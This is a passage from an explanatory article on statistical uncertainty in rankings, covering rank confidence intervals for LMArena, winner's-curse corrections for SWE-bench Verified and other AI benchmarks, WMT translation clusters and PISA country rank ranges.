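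Arena's rank spread could be too wide or too narrow. The code sample that LMArena published computes an ordinary 95% interval for each model, without adjusting for the number of models. If two models are equally good and their intervals have the same width, there is only about a 0.6% chance that the intervals don't overlap, so the spread is cautious when the group is small. But among 41 equally good models, any given model's interval has roughly an 11% chance of falling entirely above or below at least one other, and the model's spread then leaves out ranks it should include.

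Neuhof and Benjamini set out a procedure with a guarantee. For each model, test whether every other model is better and whether every other model is worse, then correct for the number of tests. With N models on the board:

best rank = 1 + the number of models shown to be better

worst rank = N − the number of models shown to be worse

For a 95% rank confidence interval, each end of the range gets half of the 5% error allowance. Holm's correction then divides that 2.5% by the number of comparisons still to be decided.

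For Fable 5's worst rank, the easy comparisons come first. Hundreds of weak models pass with tiny p-values, so few comparisons remain by the time Holm's method reaches the close ones. These were the last four in August:

| Compared with Fable 5 | Fable 5's lead | One-sided p-value | Holm's threshold | Shown to be worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 0.0006 | 0.0063 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 13 | 0.014 | 0.0083 | No |
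| Claude Opus 4.7 (thinking) | 7 | 0.029 | not reached | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 4 | 0.14 | not reached | No |

No model is shown to be better than Fable 5, but three might be, so its rank confidence interval is 1 to 4, which happens to match its rank spread. Without the correction, Qwen would have counted as worse than Fable 5, and the interval would have been 1 to 3.

Even with rank confidence intervals, overlap doesn't mean that two models are tied. For Muse Spark 1.1's best rank, the hundreds of weak models no longer help, because no test will show that they are better than Muse Spark. They stay in the count and keep the threshold low. On a board of 400 models, only Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 (thinking) would test as better than Muse Spark, so its interval would start at 3 and overlap with Fable 5's. The test between two particular models is the right check for whether they are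 tied.

Bootstrap rank intervals are poorly suited to close races because they can miss the true ranks when models are tied. The bootstrap method resamples the data, ranks the models each time, and reports the middle 95% of the ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested it on simulated leaderboards of 10 or 30 models. The intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when all the true scores differed, but only 66% of the time when some were equal. Intervals from the pairwise method contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases. If two models are exactly tied for first, each one's true rank is both 1 and 2, so a valid interval has to contain both. But resampling tends to repeat whichever order the original data happened to produce.

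### Coverage for one model or for all

The interval of 1 to 4 has marginal coverage, which means that for any one model chosen in advance, the method produces an interval containing the true rank at least 95% of the time. Simultaneous coverage is a stronger guarantee that, at least 95% of the time, every model's interval contains its true rank.

Marginal coverage is enough for a developer who wants to know where its own model stands, but not for someone who picks the leader from the table and asks how secure its position is. Neuhof and Benjamini point out that the marginal guarantee doesn't hold for a model selected after ranking, as the leader is. Simultaneous intervals remain valid whichever model the reader picks.

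Simultaneous intervals are also wider. They apply Holm's correction to every ordered pair, which on a board of 400 models makes 159,600 one-sided tests. At most one of the two tests for any pair can be significant, so the threshold never rises above 0.05/79,800, or about 0.0000006. Fable 5's 19-point lead over Muse Spark 1.1, with a p-value of about 0.000006, would no longer be statistically significant. On the rounded August scores, Fable 5's worst rank would fall from 4 to about 10 or lower. Methods that resample the data to find the threshold can give narrower valid intervals because they account for how the comparisons are related. Even so, testing the order of models 200 to 400 seems wasteful when the goal is to learn which model might be first.

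### Finding a set that contains the best

Older methods identify a leading tier of models without ranking them all. This tier contains the best model with a stated probability.

The statistician Shanti Gupta set out the basic rule, known as subset selection, in the 1950s and 1960s. It keeps every model whose score is within a fixed distance of the top score, with the distance chosen so that the set includes the true best model at least 95% of the time, whatever the true scores are. If ten models have independent scores, each with an interval of ±6, the distance is about 10.5 points. Putting all ten in order with the same overall confidence would require larger gaps, of about 13.7 points.

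In the 1980s, Jason Hsu extended this to multiple comparisons with the best, a method that gives each model an interval for the difference between its true score and the highest true score among the others. If the top two of those ten models score 1509 and 1505, the leader's interval runs from −6.5 to +14.5 points. The leader may not be the best, but it is unlikely to be more than 6.5 points behind whichever model is. A model 6.5 points behind the true best would win about 49.1% of votes against it, and most users would never notice the difference.

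Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) designed the model confidence set for comparing economic forecasts. The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally good. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the weakest model and tests the rest again. It stops when the test can no longer reject equality. Better data leave fewer models in the final set, and may leave only one. Removing weak models early also suits a leaderboard like Arena's, where most of the 400 models have no chance of being first.

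A model in such a set isn't necessarily as good as the leader. It may stay in only because it has very few votes and its score is therefore imprecise, as Qwen did under Rank (UB).

### Differences too small to matter

With enough data, a rank confidence interval can shrink to one place even when the models are almost identical. Neuhof and Benjamini deal with this by adding an indifference margin to each test, which then checks whether model A is better than model B by more than an amount that would matter in practice. Setting the margin to zero gives the ordinary test of whether A is better at all.

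One possible margin is 10 Arena points, which corresponds to winning 51.4% of votes. Fable 5 led Muse Spark 1.1 by 19 ±8.5 points, so even the low end of the interval, 10.5, clears the margin when this pair is tested alone. Fable 5 led Opus 4.6 by 12 ±7.2 points. That interval excludes zero, but the lead could be as small as 4.8 points, so it doesn't clear the margin.

Unlike an equivalence test, a test with an indifference margin can't show that two models are close. Analysts again have to choose the margin before seeing the results, or use separate data to choose it.

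### What counts as one observation

All these methods need a standard error for the difference between two models, and its size depends on what the analyst treats as the sampled unit. Neuhof and Benjamini's MMLU study shows how much this choice can change a ranking. Their data had 100 questions for each of 57 subjects and 100 differently worded prompts for each question, or 570,000 answers per model.

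Each model's rank confidence interval contained a single rank when the analysis treated every answer as a separate observation. Treating the 57 subjects as the units widened the intervals so that they overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The average gap between any two models was the same in both analyses, but its standard error was larger in the second.

Suppose model A beats model B by 1 point on average, and they disagree on 30% of answers. If the 570,000 answers are treated as independent, the standard error is about 0.07 points and the lead looks overwhelming. But if the gap varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error with 57 subjects is 6/√57, or 0.8 points. The 95% interval then runs from −0.6 to +2.6, and B might well come out ahead on another 57 subjects.

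Neuhof and Benjamini checked whether the intervals were wider only because there were fewer units. Treating the 100 prompt wordings as the units gave narrow intervals again, and cutting the wordings to 57 changed them little, so the ranking did depend more on subject than on wording. A 2-point indifference margin made the intervals overlap under all three choices of unit, so some of the apparently certain ranks had rested on very small gaps. Nearly half the subjects (27 of 57) barely separated the models, with at least 14 of the 15 possibly in the top three.

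Treating MMLU's subjects as a sample of all human knowledge is an assumption, because they weren't chosen at random. Still, a conclusion based on that assumption is closer to what most readers want than one about MMLU's questions alone. Arena treats each vote as the unit when it computes its intervals, so its rank spreads also depend on that choice.

Someone with a new kind of work may care more about a model's rank on that work than its average rank. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* offers a rank prediction interval for this purpose. The method computes a rank confidence interval for each subject, sorts the best ranks and the worst ranks from these intervals, and drops a small share at the extremes. With 57 subjects, 95% intervals within each subject, and a further 10% allowance for differences between subjects, it would drop the most extreme value at each end. The resulting range would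 contain the model's true rank on a new subject at least 85% of the time, provided the new subject came from the same population as the old ones.

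## SWE-bench Verified and the inflated score of the leader

A model at the top of a leaderboard usually got there partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high. SWE-bench Verified is good for measuring this effect because its task-by-task results are public, which lets anyone re-rank the entries on a different set of tasks. The benchmark has 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system must change the code to resolve each issue, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. In February 2026, two of the 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%.

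### Why the top score is too high

Suppose five models are equally good, each with a true score of 79%, and their observed scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard error of 1.8 points. A model picked in advance is as likely to score below 79% as above it. But the highest of the five scores is above 79% in 97% of cases, and on average it is 1.16 standard errors, or 2.1 points, too high. This bias is called the winner's curse, and it comes from picking the highest score after seeing the results.

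The effect grows with the number of close competitors:

| Equally good models | Average inflation, independent scores | Average inflation, correlation of 0.5 | Chance that the leader's 95% interval contains its true score (independent scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points | 95% |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points | 88% |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 78% |
| 20 | 3.4 points | 2.4 points | 60% |

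*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics, points out that an ordinary 95% interval is valid for a model chosen in advance but loses that guarantee when the model is chosen using the data. The last column illustrates this.

Testing the models on the same tasks reduces the inflation for the same reason that pairing reduces the standard error of a difference. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' scores, both are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Wang's rule of thumb, that a paired difference has about the same standard error as one score, corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The invented models A and B had a higher correlation, about 0.64. With five models like them, the leader's score would be inflated by 1.3 points.

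The winner's score is barely inflated when one model is far ahead, because that model doesn't need luck to win. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu and colleagues simulated two models on 500 tasks. When the true scores were 50.0% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43% of the time, and the winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, the inflation was less than 0.01 points.

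### Estimating the inflation by resampling

The true scores on a real leaderboard are unknown, so Xu and colleagues treat the observed results as if they were the truth and simulate new leaderboards from them. For SWE-bench Verified, each simulation makes 268 random draws, with replacement, from the 500 tasks and ranks all 173 entries on the drawn tasks. It then subtracts the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. Each drawn task keeps the results of all 173 entries, so the simulation preserves the correlation between the entries' results.

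After 5,000 resamples, the winner's average excess is about 1.5 points. Scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500, so the final step multiplies the excess by √(268/500), or 0.73, to give 1.12 points. The same calculation gives an adjustment for every other position in the table.

Statisticians call this an m-out-of-N bootstrap, because each resample has m tasks from a benchmark of N. The ordinary bootstrap, with m equal to N, fails at ties here, as it does for rank intervals, because it tends to repeat the observed order. If one of two equally good models led by one standard error of the difference through luck, it would win 84% of the resamples when it should win half. A bigger benchmark doesn't help, because the typical accidental gap and the noise shrink together. Smaller resamples have more noise around the same gap, so each model's share of wins moves closer to half.

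The lucky model would still win 77% of resamples of 268 tasks, so resamples of that size only partly solve the problem. It would win 56% of resamples of 12 tasks, but resamples that small also hide real differences between models. In the simulation with true scores of 50% and 60%, where there was almost no inflation, the method subtracted 0.18 points with resamples of 268 tasks and 0.82 points with resamples of 41.

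Before seeing the results, Xu and colleagues set m, the number of tasks per resample, to N raised to the power 0.9. In their simulations, this default was within 8% of the most accurate setting unless every model was tied. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment for first place ranges from 1.91 down to 1.12 points between 12 and 268 tasks per resample. The default is also cautious, since it gave the smallest adjustment in that range on all 14 benchmarks they examined.

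The inflation is 0.90 points in the main results and 1.12 in the robustness checks. According to an appendix, the figures differ because two entries had exactly the same score. The main table averages the adjustments for first and second place and applies the average to both, while the robustness checks break the tie by a fixed rule and report first place alone. The adjustment for second place must therefore be about 0.68. A leaderboard that used a tie-break to name one winner would have the larger inflation at the top.

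### Rank probabilities and the leading tier

The rank probability matrix records the share of the same resamples in which each entry took each rank. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples and the third entry in 26.4%, leaving about 14% for all the others. These figures estimate how often each entry would come first on a new set of tasks, not the probability that it is truly the best.

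Each entry's 80% rank interval leaves out the most extreme 10% of its ranks at either end.

| Raw rank | Agent program and model | Score | Adjusted score | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus (medium) | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 1–2 | Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 3 | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| 4 | live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2–13 |
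| 5–7 | Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–15 |
| 5–7 | EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–15 |
| 5–7 | mini-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus (high) | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–16 |

The adjustment lowers the score a user should expect from the leader but barely affects the order, so the entry with the highest observed score usually remains the best single guess.

Xu and colleagues form tiers by adding entries one at a time from the top of the table. An entry joins the current tier if at least one rank lies in its interval and in the intervals of all the entries already in that tier. Otherwise it starts a new tier. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries, whose intervals all contain rank 6, and the whole table has 15 tiers.

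Only some of the thirteen entries in the leading tier are plausible candidates for first place. The fourth entry's interval begins at rank 2, the next three begin at 3, and the entries tied for ninth begin at 5. These entries are in the tier because they and the leaders could all plausibly rank sixth. A buyer who wants to know which entries might be the best would get a shorter list from the first-place probabilities.

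The tier also grows with the level chosen for the intervals, from 13 entries at 80% to 15 at 90%, 24 at 95%, and 29 at 99%. Whatever the level, the intervals lack the guarantee of rank confidence intervals built from pairwise tests. Xu and colleagues describe their intervals as summaries of the resampled ranks, without simultaneous coverage.

### Thirteen records in one year

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated inflation of the leaders' scores. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers claim a new record only when their lead is larger than the inflation.

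The comparison is rough because the 0.9-point inflation applies to the February 2026 table, and the inflation of an earlier record depended on which entries were competing then. The 0.9-point standard is also lenient. If a new entry and the old leader disagreed on 60 tasks, as models A and B did, the new entry would need a 3-point lead for the difference to be statistically significant.

A series of record scores is weak evidence of progress, because a record can only go up. If 100 equally good systems entered in turn, about five would set a record, counting the first. SWE-bench scores have since risen far too much for luck to explain, but many of the individual records could have been luck.

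### Does the correction work?

In the first of two tests of the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves. They used one half to pick the winner and estimate its inflation, then scored that winner on the other half. The other half played no part in the selection, so it gives an unbiased score. They repeated this 200 times on each of 14 benchmarks. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points.

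On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks, the correction reduced the overestimate of the winner's score from 7.8 points to 3.2. The correction works best when the top scores are close, and on the combined LiveBench tasks, where one model was clearly ahead, it turned an error of +0.24 into −0.61.

The second test used simulated benchmarks, whose true scores are known. Xu and colleagues fitted a model of ability and task difficulty to the SWE-bench Verified results, generated 100 artificial leaderboards from it, and compared four corrections for the top entry's score.

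| Correction | Average error (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes estimates how widely the true scores are spread and pulls each observed score towards the average accordingly. It did little here, probably because the 173 entries differ so much in quality that most of the variation in their scores looks real. Sample splitting removed almost all the average error, but its adjustments varied more from one leaderboard to the next.

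The last column of the table shows that even the best method leaves a typical error of about 1.5 points. The method removes the inflation that selection causes on average, but it can't measure how lucky a particular winner was. An adjusted score of 78.3% is therefore a better estimate than 79.2%, but it could easily be wrong by more than the 0.9 points between them.

### The same correction on 14 benchmarks

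Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. The adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. The leading tier had more than one model on 12 of the 14. The snapshots date from August 2024 to April 2026, so some of the models were already old.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
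| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

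The two largest adjustments are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Having many entries matters less if few are close to the top, as on AlpacaEval 2. WildBench has the smallest adjustment, partly because its AI judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. These scores usually vary less than pass-or-fail results, so luck on a few tasks moves the average less. Two models still share WildBench's top tier, so a small adjustment doesn't mean there is a clear winner.

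When the leaders are nearly tied, halving the inflation of the top score takes about four times as many tasks. Starting from the 1.12-point estimate for SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues calculate that reducing the inflation to 0.5 points would take about 2,500 tasks, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 63,000. These figures assume that the same entries compete on the same kind of task.

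### Confidence intervals for a winner

Economists have the same problem when they choose a policy because it did best in a trial. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) develops confidence intervals for the true value of whichever option comes first. Xu and colleagues' method gives a corrected score but no confidence interval.

The main example in *Inference on Winners* is JOBSTART, a 1980s experiment that offered job training to high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. At the San Jose site, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group over two years. The government tried to copy the programme at 12 other sites, where participants earned about $1,100 less than the control group. The winner's curse seems an obvious explanation. In simulations based on the JOBSTART results, the winning site's estimate was too high almost 90% of the time, and ordinary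 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 82% of the time.

But for the actual San Jose result, the correction changed the estimate by at most $3. San Jose was so far ahead that luck had hardly affected which site won, so Andrews and colleagues concluded that the programme really did work worse elsewhere. The original standard errors are lost, so they used reconstructed ones, but the conclusion held even when these were changed by large amounts.

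Their first method is conditional on which option won. The winner's score must have been higher than the runner-up's, so the method finds the true value that would make the observed score typical among scores above that cut-off. Suppose two models have independent scores with a standard error of 1.8 points, and the leader has 79.2%. If the runner-up has 75.2%, the corrected estimate is still 79.2%. If the runner-up has 78.8%, the estimate falls to 73.9%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 82%. The interval extends so low because a much weaker model rarely wins, but when it does, its score is usually just above the cut-off, so a narrow win can hardly rule out a weak model. For an exact tie, such as the one on SWE-bench Verified, the method gives no finite estimate.

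Another approach, projection, widens the ordinary interval enough to cover all the options at once. In the two-model example, this gives 79.2 ± 4.0 points regardless of the runner-up's score. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid of the two methods, which uses the conditional calculation but limits how far the interval can extend. The hybrid intervals are valid on average across the possible winners, but not guaranteed to be valid for each one.

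The difference is large when many options are close. For a housing programme, Andrews and colleagues looked at neighbourhoods chosen for their estimated effect on children's later incomes. Ordinary intervals were 1.1 percentile points wide on average, hybrid intervals 3.6 and conditional intervals 21.5. The average estimated benefit fell from 12.3 percentile points to 10.3 with the hybrid method and 8.2 with the conditional one.

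For a leaderboard with a near-tie at the top, the hybrid is the more useful of these methods, though a newer one might do better. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the choice of winners, which shortens the conditional intervals while selecting almost the same options. They list estimating the abilities of top-ranked models on leaderboards as one use of the method.

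Testing the winner on new tasks also avoids the problem and needs no special statistics. Holding back half of the existing tasks for this test makes the choice of winner less reliable, because it is based on fewer tasks. In the JOBSTART simulations, using only half of the data to choose a site reduced the chosen site's average benefit by more than a quarter.

### Entries combine a model with an agent program

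The two entries tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified used the same language model, Claude 4.5 Opus, with different agent programs. An agent program is the software that lets a model search the code, run commands and edit files. Claude 4.5 Opus came first with one program or the other in about 60% of the resamples, partly because it had more than one entry near the top, and each entry is another chance of a lucky score.

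The choice of program can change a model's score by more than the gaps between leading models. On the leaderboard of the testing company Vals AI, GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% with the simple program mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% with Codex and 76.2% with Factory (Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*). The official site has a separate "Bash Only" table in which every model uses mini-SWE-agent. When Xu and colleagues corrected that table, the top score fell from 76.8% to 75.7%, and six of its 41 models were in the leading tier.

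The tasks aren't independent either, since they come from only 12 projects. Xu and colleagues checked the effect of this with a version of the method that moves all the tasks from one project up or down together. The adjustment for first place hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to 4, and the third entry became the most frequent winner, at 33.8%. Some of the shrinkage probably comes from the noise level, since this version uses that of the full 500 tasks and the main method uses the greater noise of 268. Twelve projects are also too few for a reliable result, so the smaller tier doesn't show that the ranking is more certain than it first appeared.

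The correction adjusts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. It doesn't adjust for faulty tests, models that have seen the answers, or selective reporting, such as a developer testing several versions privately and submitting the best one.

### Faulty tests and the scores of September 2026

On SWE-bench Verified, these other errors are probably larger than the winner's curse. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026)). These faulty tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an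 error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*).

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about seven times the estimated inflation of the leaders' scores. Memorization may not explain all 31, but a model that has memorized a few more answers than its rivals could easily take first place.

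Scores have risen a great deal since then. In the Vals AI table of 1 September 2026, in which nearly all the models use mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Claude Opus 4.5, the model the leaders used in February, is 38th with 76.4%.

The published totals alone show that the top three are statistically tied. Opus 5 solved 485 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 481. The strongest possible evidence for Opus 5 would be that it solved everything Sol did and four more tasks, but even that difference wouldn't be significant, because four fair coin tosses all land on the same side 12.5% of the time. Seven models are within 2 points of each other, and their scores vary about as much as those of seven equally good models would by chance. If they were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the top score would be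 about 0.9 points too high.

Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The flaws may have been less of an obstacle than the reviewers thought, or the model may have been trained on the published fixes. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

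## Groups instead of winners in machine translation contests and PISA

WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, runs a contest between translation systems and groups those it treats as tied into clusters. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds and gives each country a range of ranks.

### How WMT forms clusters

WMT relies on human raters. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs, with human ratings for half of the pairs. For most of the human-rated pairs, professional annotators used Error Span Annotation, in which they mark each stretch of text that contains an error, label the error minor or major, and then score the translation from 0 to 100.

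In 2026 the raters marked 561,481 errors in 102,060 items from 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026), a paper by one of the entrants. About 81% of the translated segments had only one rating, so a single strict or lenient rater could easily move a segment's score. WMT (2026) planned to reduce this problem with "contrastive" ratings, in which a rater judges rival translations of the same text together, so that a strict rater marks down all of them.

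WMT's traditional test for comparing two systems is the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. It pools both systems' scores, sorts them, and checks whether one system's scores rank higher than chance would explain. Because only the order counts, a few extreme scores have little influence. Both systems translated the same texts, but the test doesn't pair their scores by text, so it can miss real differences.

The tests also give each system a range of ranks, as in Neuhof and Benjamini's method, by placing it below every system that is significantly better and above every system that is significantly worse.

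Clusters need a stricter condition. WMT draws a line between two neighbours only if every system above the line is significantly better than every system below it. An invented contest with four systems shows how much this can hide:

| System | Significantly better than | Rank range |
|---|---|---|
| A | C and D | 1–2 |
| B | D | 1–3 |
| C | none | 2–4 |
| D | none | 3–4 |

Each system is tied with its neighbour, so all four share one cluster, even though A is clearly better than C and D. A stricter rule could allow no significant differences within a cluster, but it would put at least two tied systems in different clusters.

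The number of clusters also depends on how the ratings are collected. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared eight systems using WMT's own ratings, new ratings made by the same method, and ratings made under a new protocol called RATE.

| Ratings | Clusters in the first comparison | Clusters in the second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own | 2 | 4 |
| Same method, new ratings | 6 | 5 |
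| RATE | 7 | 8 |

In the first comparison, WMT's ratings put seven of the eight systems in one cluster. The new ratings of the same translations split the systems into six clusters, so the large cluster reflected weak evidence rather than equal quality. The finer clusters still didn't settle which system was best, because different protocols and metrics ranked the systems differently. Even a protocol that separates all eight systems can measure something a given user doesn't care about.

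None of WMT's stated goals for the contest requires a single winner. They include testing current methods, creating public test sets and helping newcomers. Even so, WMT recommended in its 2026 instructions that entrants build on "the top constrained system Hunyuan" from the year before. Constrained systems are smaller models whose developers release the weights. In 2026 WMT stopped publishing preliminary results based on automatic scoring, so entrants can no longer quote that ranking before the human ratings are ready.

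### Ranges of ranks in PISA

PISA tests a sample of students in each country. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, the OECD's secretary-general, Cormann (2026), compared this to an opinion poll. In the 2025 round, more than 760,000 students represented about 33 million. A different sample would have given each country a slightly different score.

The students are also clustered in schools. Estonia tested 6,304 students at 204 schools, or about 31 per school. If a country drew that many students independently and its science scores had the OECD's average standard deviation of 99 points, the standard error of its mean would be 99/√6,304, or 1.2 points. But on average 31% of the variation in scores is between schools. With a simple random sample of schools, clustering therefore multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 30 × 0.31), or 3.2, to give 4.0 points. Countries reduce the error by sampling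 separately from different types of school.

For each country, OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* lists the others whose science scores are not significantly different. Applying WMT's method to those lists gives the ranges below. The last column shows the clusters that WMT's rule would produce.

| Country | Science score | Raw rank | Rank range | Size of cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese regions | 597 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
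| Japan | 538 | 5 | 3–5 | 3 |
| Estonia | 527 | 6 | 6–7 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 511 | 8 | 8–12 | 30 |
| Finland | 504 | 12 | 10–15 | 30 |
| United States | 502 | 13 | 8–21 | 30 |
| Ireland | 500 | 15 | 12–19 | 30 |
| Türkiye | 494 | 19 | 14–21 | 30 |
| Lithuania | 488 | 22 | 20–29 | 30 |
| Latvia | 468 | 37 | 36–37 | 30 |

WMT's rule would sort the 91 PISA participants into eight clusters. One cluster would contain 30 participants, from the United Kingdom to Latvia, because a chain of ties connects them, although Latvia itself is tied only with Norway. The United Kingdom and Latvia are 43 points apart, or about two years of schooling by the OECD's rough conversion, which the OECD warns against applying mechanically to gaps between countries. Latvia's rank range of 36 to 37 is far more informative than its cluster.

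The size of a gap alone doesn't determine whether it is statistically significant. Brunei's 4-point lead over Montenegro is significant, but the Palestinian Authority's 22-point lead over Zambia is not, because Zambia's score is much less precise.

These ranges are narrower than simultaneous rank confidence intervals would be. The participants form 4,095 pairs, and a 4-point lead could hardly remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all of them. With that correction, a gap would have to be about 2.2 times as large to be significant, and Lithuania's range would widen from 20–29 to roughly 14–34.

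Mogstad and colleagues applied their method for rank confidence intervals to earlier PISA scores from developed countries. They found that the conclusions about which countries did best and worst in reading, mathematics and science were fairly robust to the uncertainty. The 2025 science scores have a similar pattern at the top, where the gaps are large. In the middle, many countries have almost the same score. For example, Brunei (46th) is only 5 points ahead of Greece (52nd).

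### What governments and newspapers reported

The OECD's 2025 chapter on student performance includes the table of ties, but its figure on ranges of ranks is in an online supplement. Tes, an education magazine, explains that each country gets an upper and a lower rank because PISA tests only a sample. Other coverage mostly used single ranks.

In PISA 2025, Ireland scored 500 in reading and Estonia scored 499. In The Irish Post's *Irish students perform significantly above EU peers*, the Irish minister Naughton called Irish students "first in the EU for reading, third for science and fourth for mathematics". The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Summary of Estonia's PISA 2025 results* (2026) ranked Estonia second in Europe for reading and added that Ireland's 1-point lead was not significant. In science, Ireland ranked third in the EU but was statistically tied with Finland, Austria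 and Poland, so its rank could have been anywhere from second to fifth.

The Estonian summary uses a range in one place, ranking Estonia 1st to 3rd in science among OECD countries. This doesn't match the OECD's table, in which Japan is significantly ahead of Estonia, so the range should start at 2nd. Correcting for multiple comparisons might produce the wider range, but the ministry doesn't explain its method. Elsewhere the summary gives single ranks, and it ends with a numbered list of every participant.

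Bianet's *Turkey posts significant gains in PISA 2025 while socioeconomic gaps persist* reported that Türkiye ranked 19th in science and had risen 15 places. The single rank was imprecise, but it correctly showed that Türkiye had moved up. Türkiye's range of ranks, 14 to 21, is well above its previous 34th place, and its score rose by 18 points. Schools Week's *PISA 2025* (2026) described the results as "league tables" and reported that England had "risen up the international rankings".

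A small news site, The Northern Voices, warned its readers that many countries were statistically tied. It praised Lithuania's national agency for publishing the country's position as 20th to 29th of 91, calling this "the honest way to do it". The OECD's science table gives the same range.

These few reports show that publishing ranges doesn't stop others from quoting single ranks, though they are not a representative sample of the coverage. To learn how readers respond to ranges, researchers would have to give some readers ranges and others single ranks, then compare what each group concluded about the countries.

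### The case against publishing groups

One objection is that the borders between groups are as noisy as the ranks they replace. In the PISA science table, Armenia's 6-point lead over Kyrgyzstan is statistically significant. If it weren't, WMT's rule would merge a cluster of nine countries with a cluster of twelve. Only a tie between Malta and Ukraine connects the United Arab Emirates, Viet Nam and Malta to the 30 countries below them. If the gap between those two were significant, that cluster would split in two.

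This argument is good against clusters but much weaker against ranges. If the test between Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had gone the other way, Armenia's worst rank and Kyrgyzstan's best rank would each have moved by one place, and every other range would have stayed the same. Clusters also have another problem. If the organisers allow borders between tied systems, a translation system just below the top cluster may be tied with several systems in it but not count as a joint winner.

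Groups and ranges can also reward imprecision, as Arena's old ranking did. Finland scored two points higher than the United States in science, but its best possible rank is 10th, while the United States' is 8th. The United States' score is less precise, so it is statistically tied with the United Kingdom, which scored nine points higher. Quoting only the best possible ranks would put the United States ahead of Finland. Publishing both ends of the range shows the imprecision, since the United States could rank as low as 21st and Finland no lower than 15th.

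A more practical complaint is that someone choosing a translation system learns almost nothing from a cluster that contains seven of the eight candidates. Only better evidence, such as more ratings or paired tests, can fix this, because splitting the cluster by raw score wouldn't show which system is better. Organisers can still publish the scores alongside the groups. The OECD's lists of ties also let readers check any pair, though few people will read all 91 rows.

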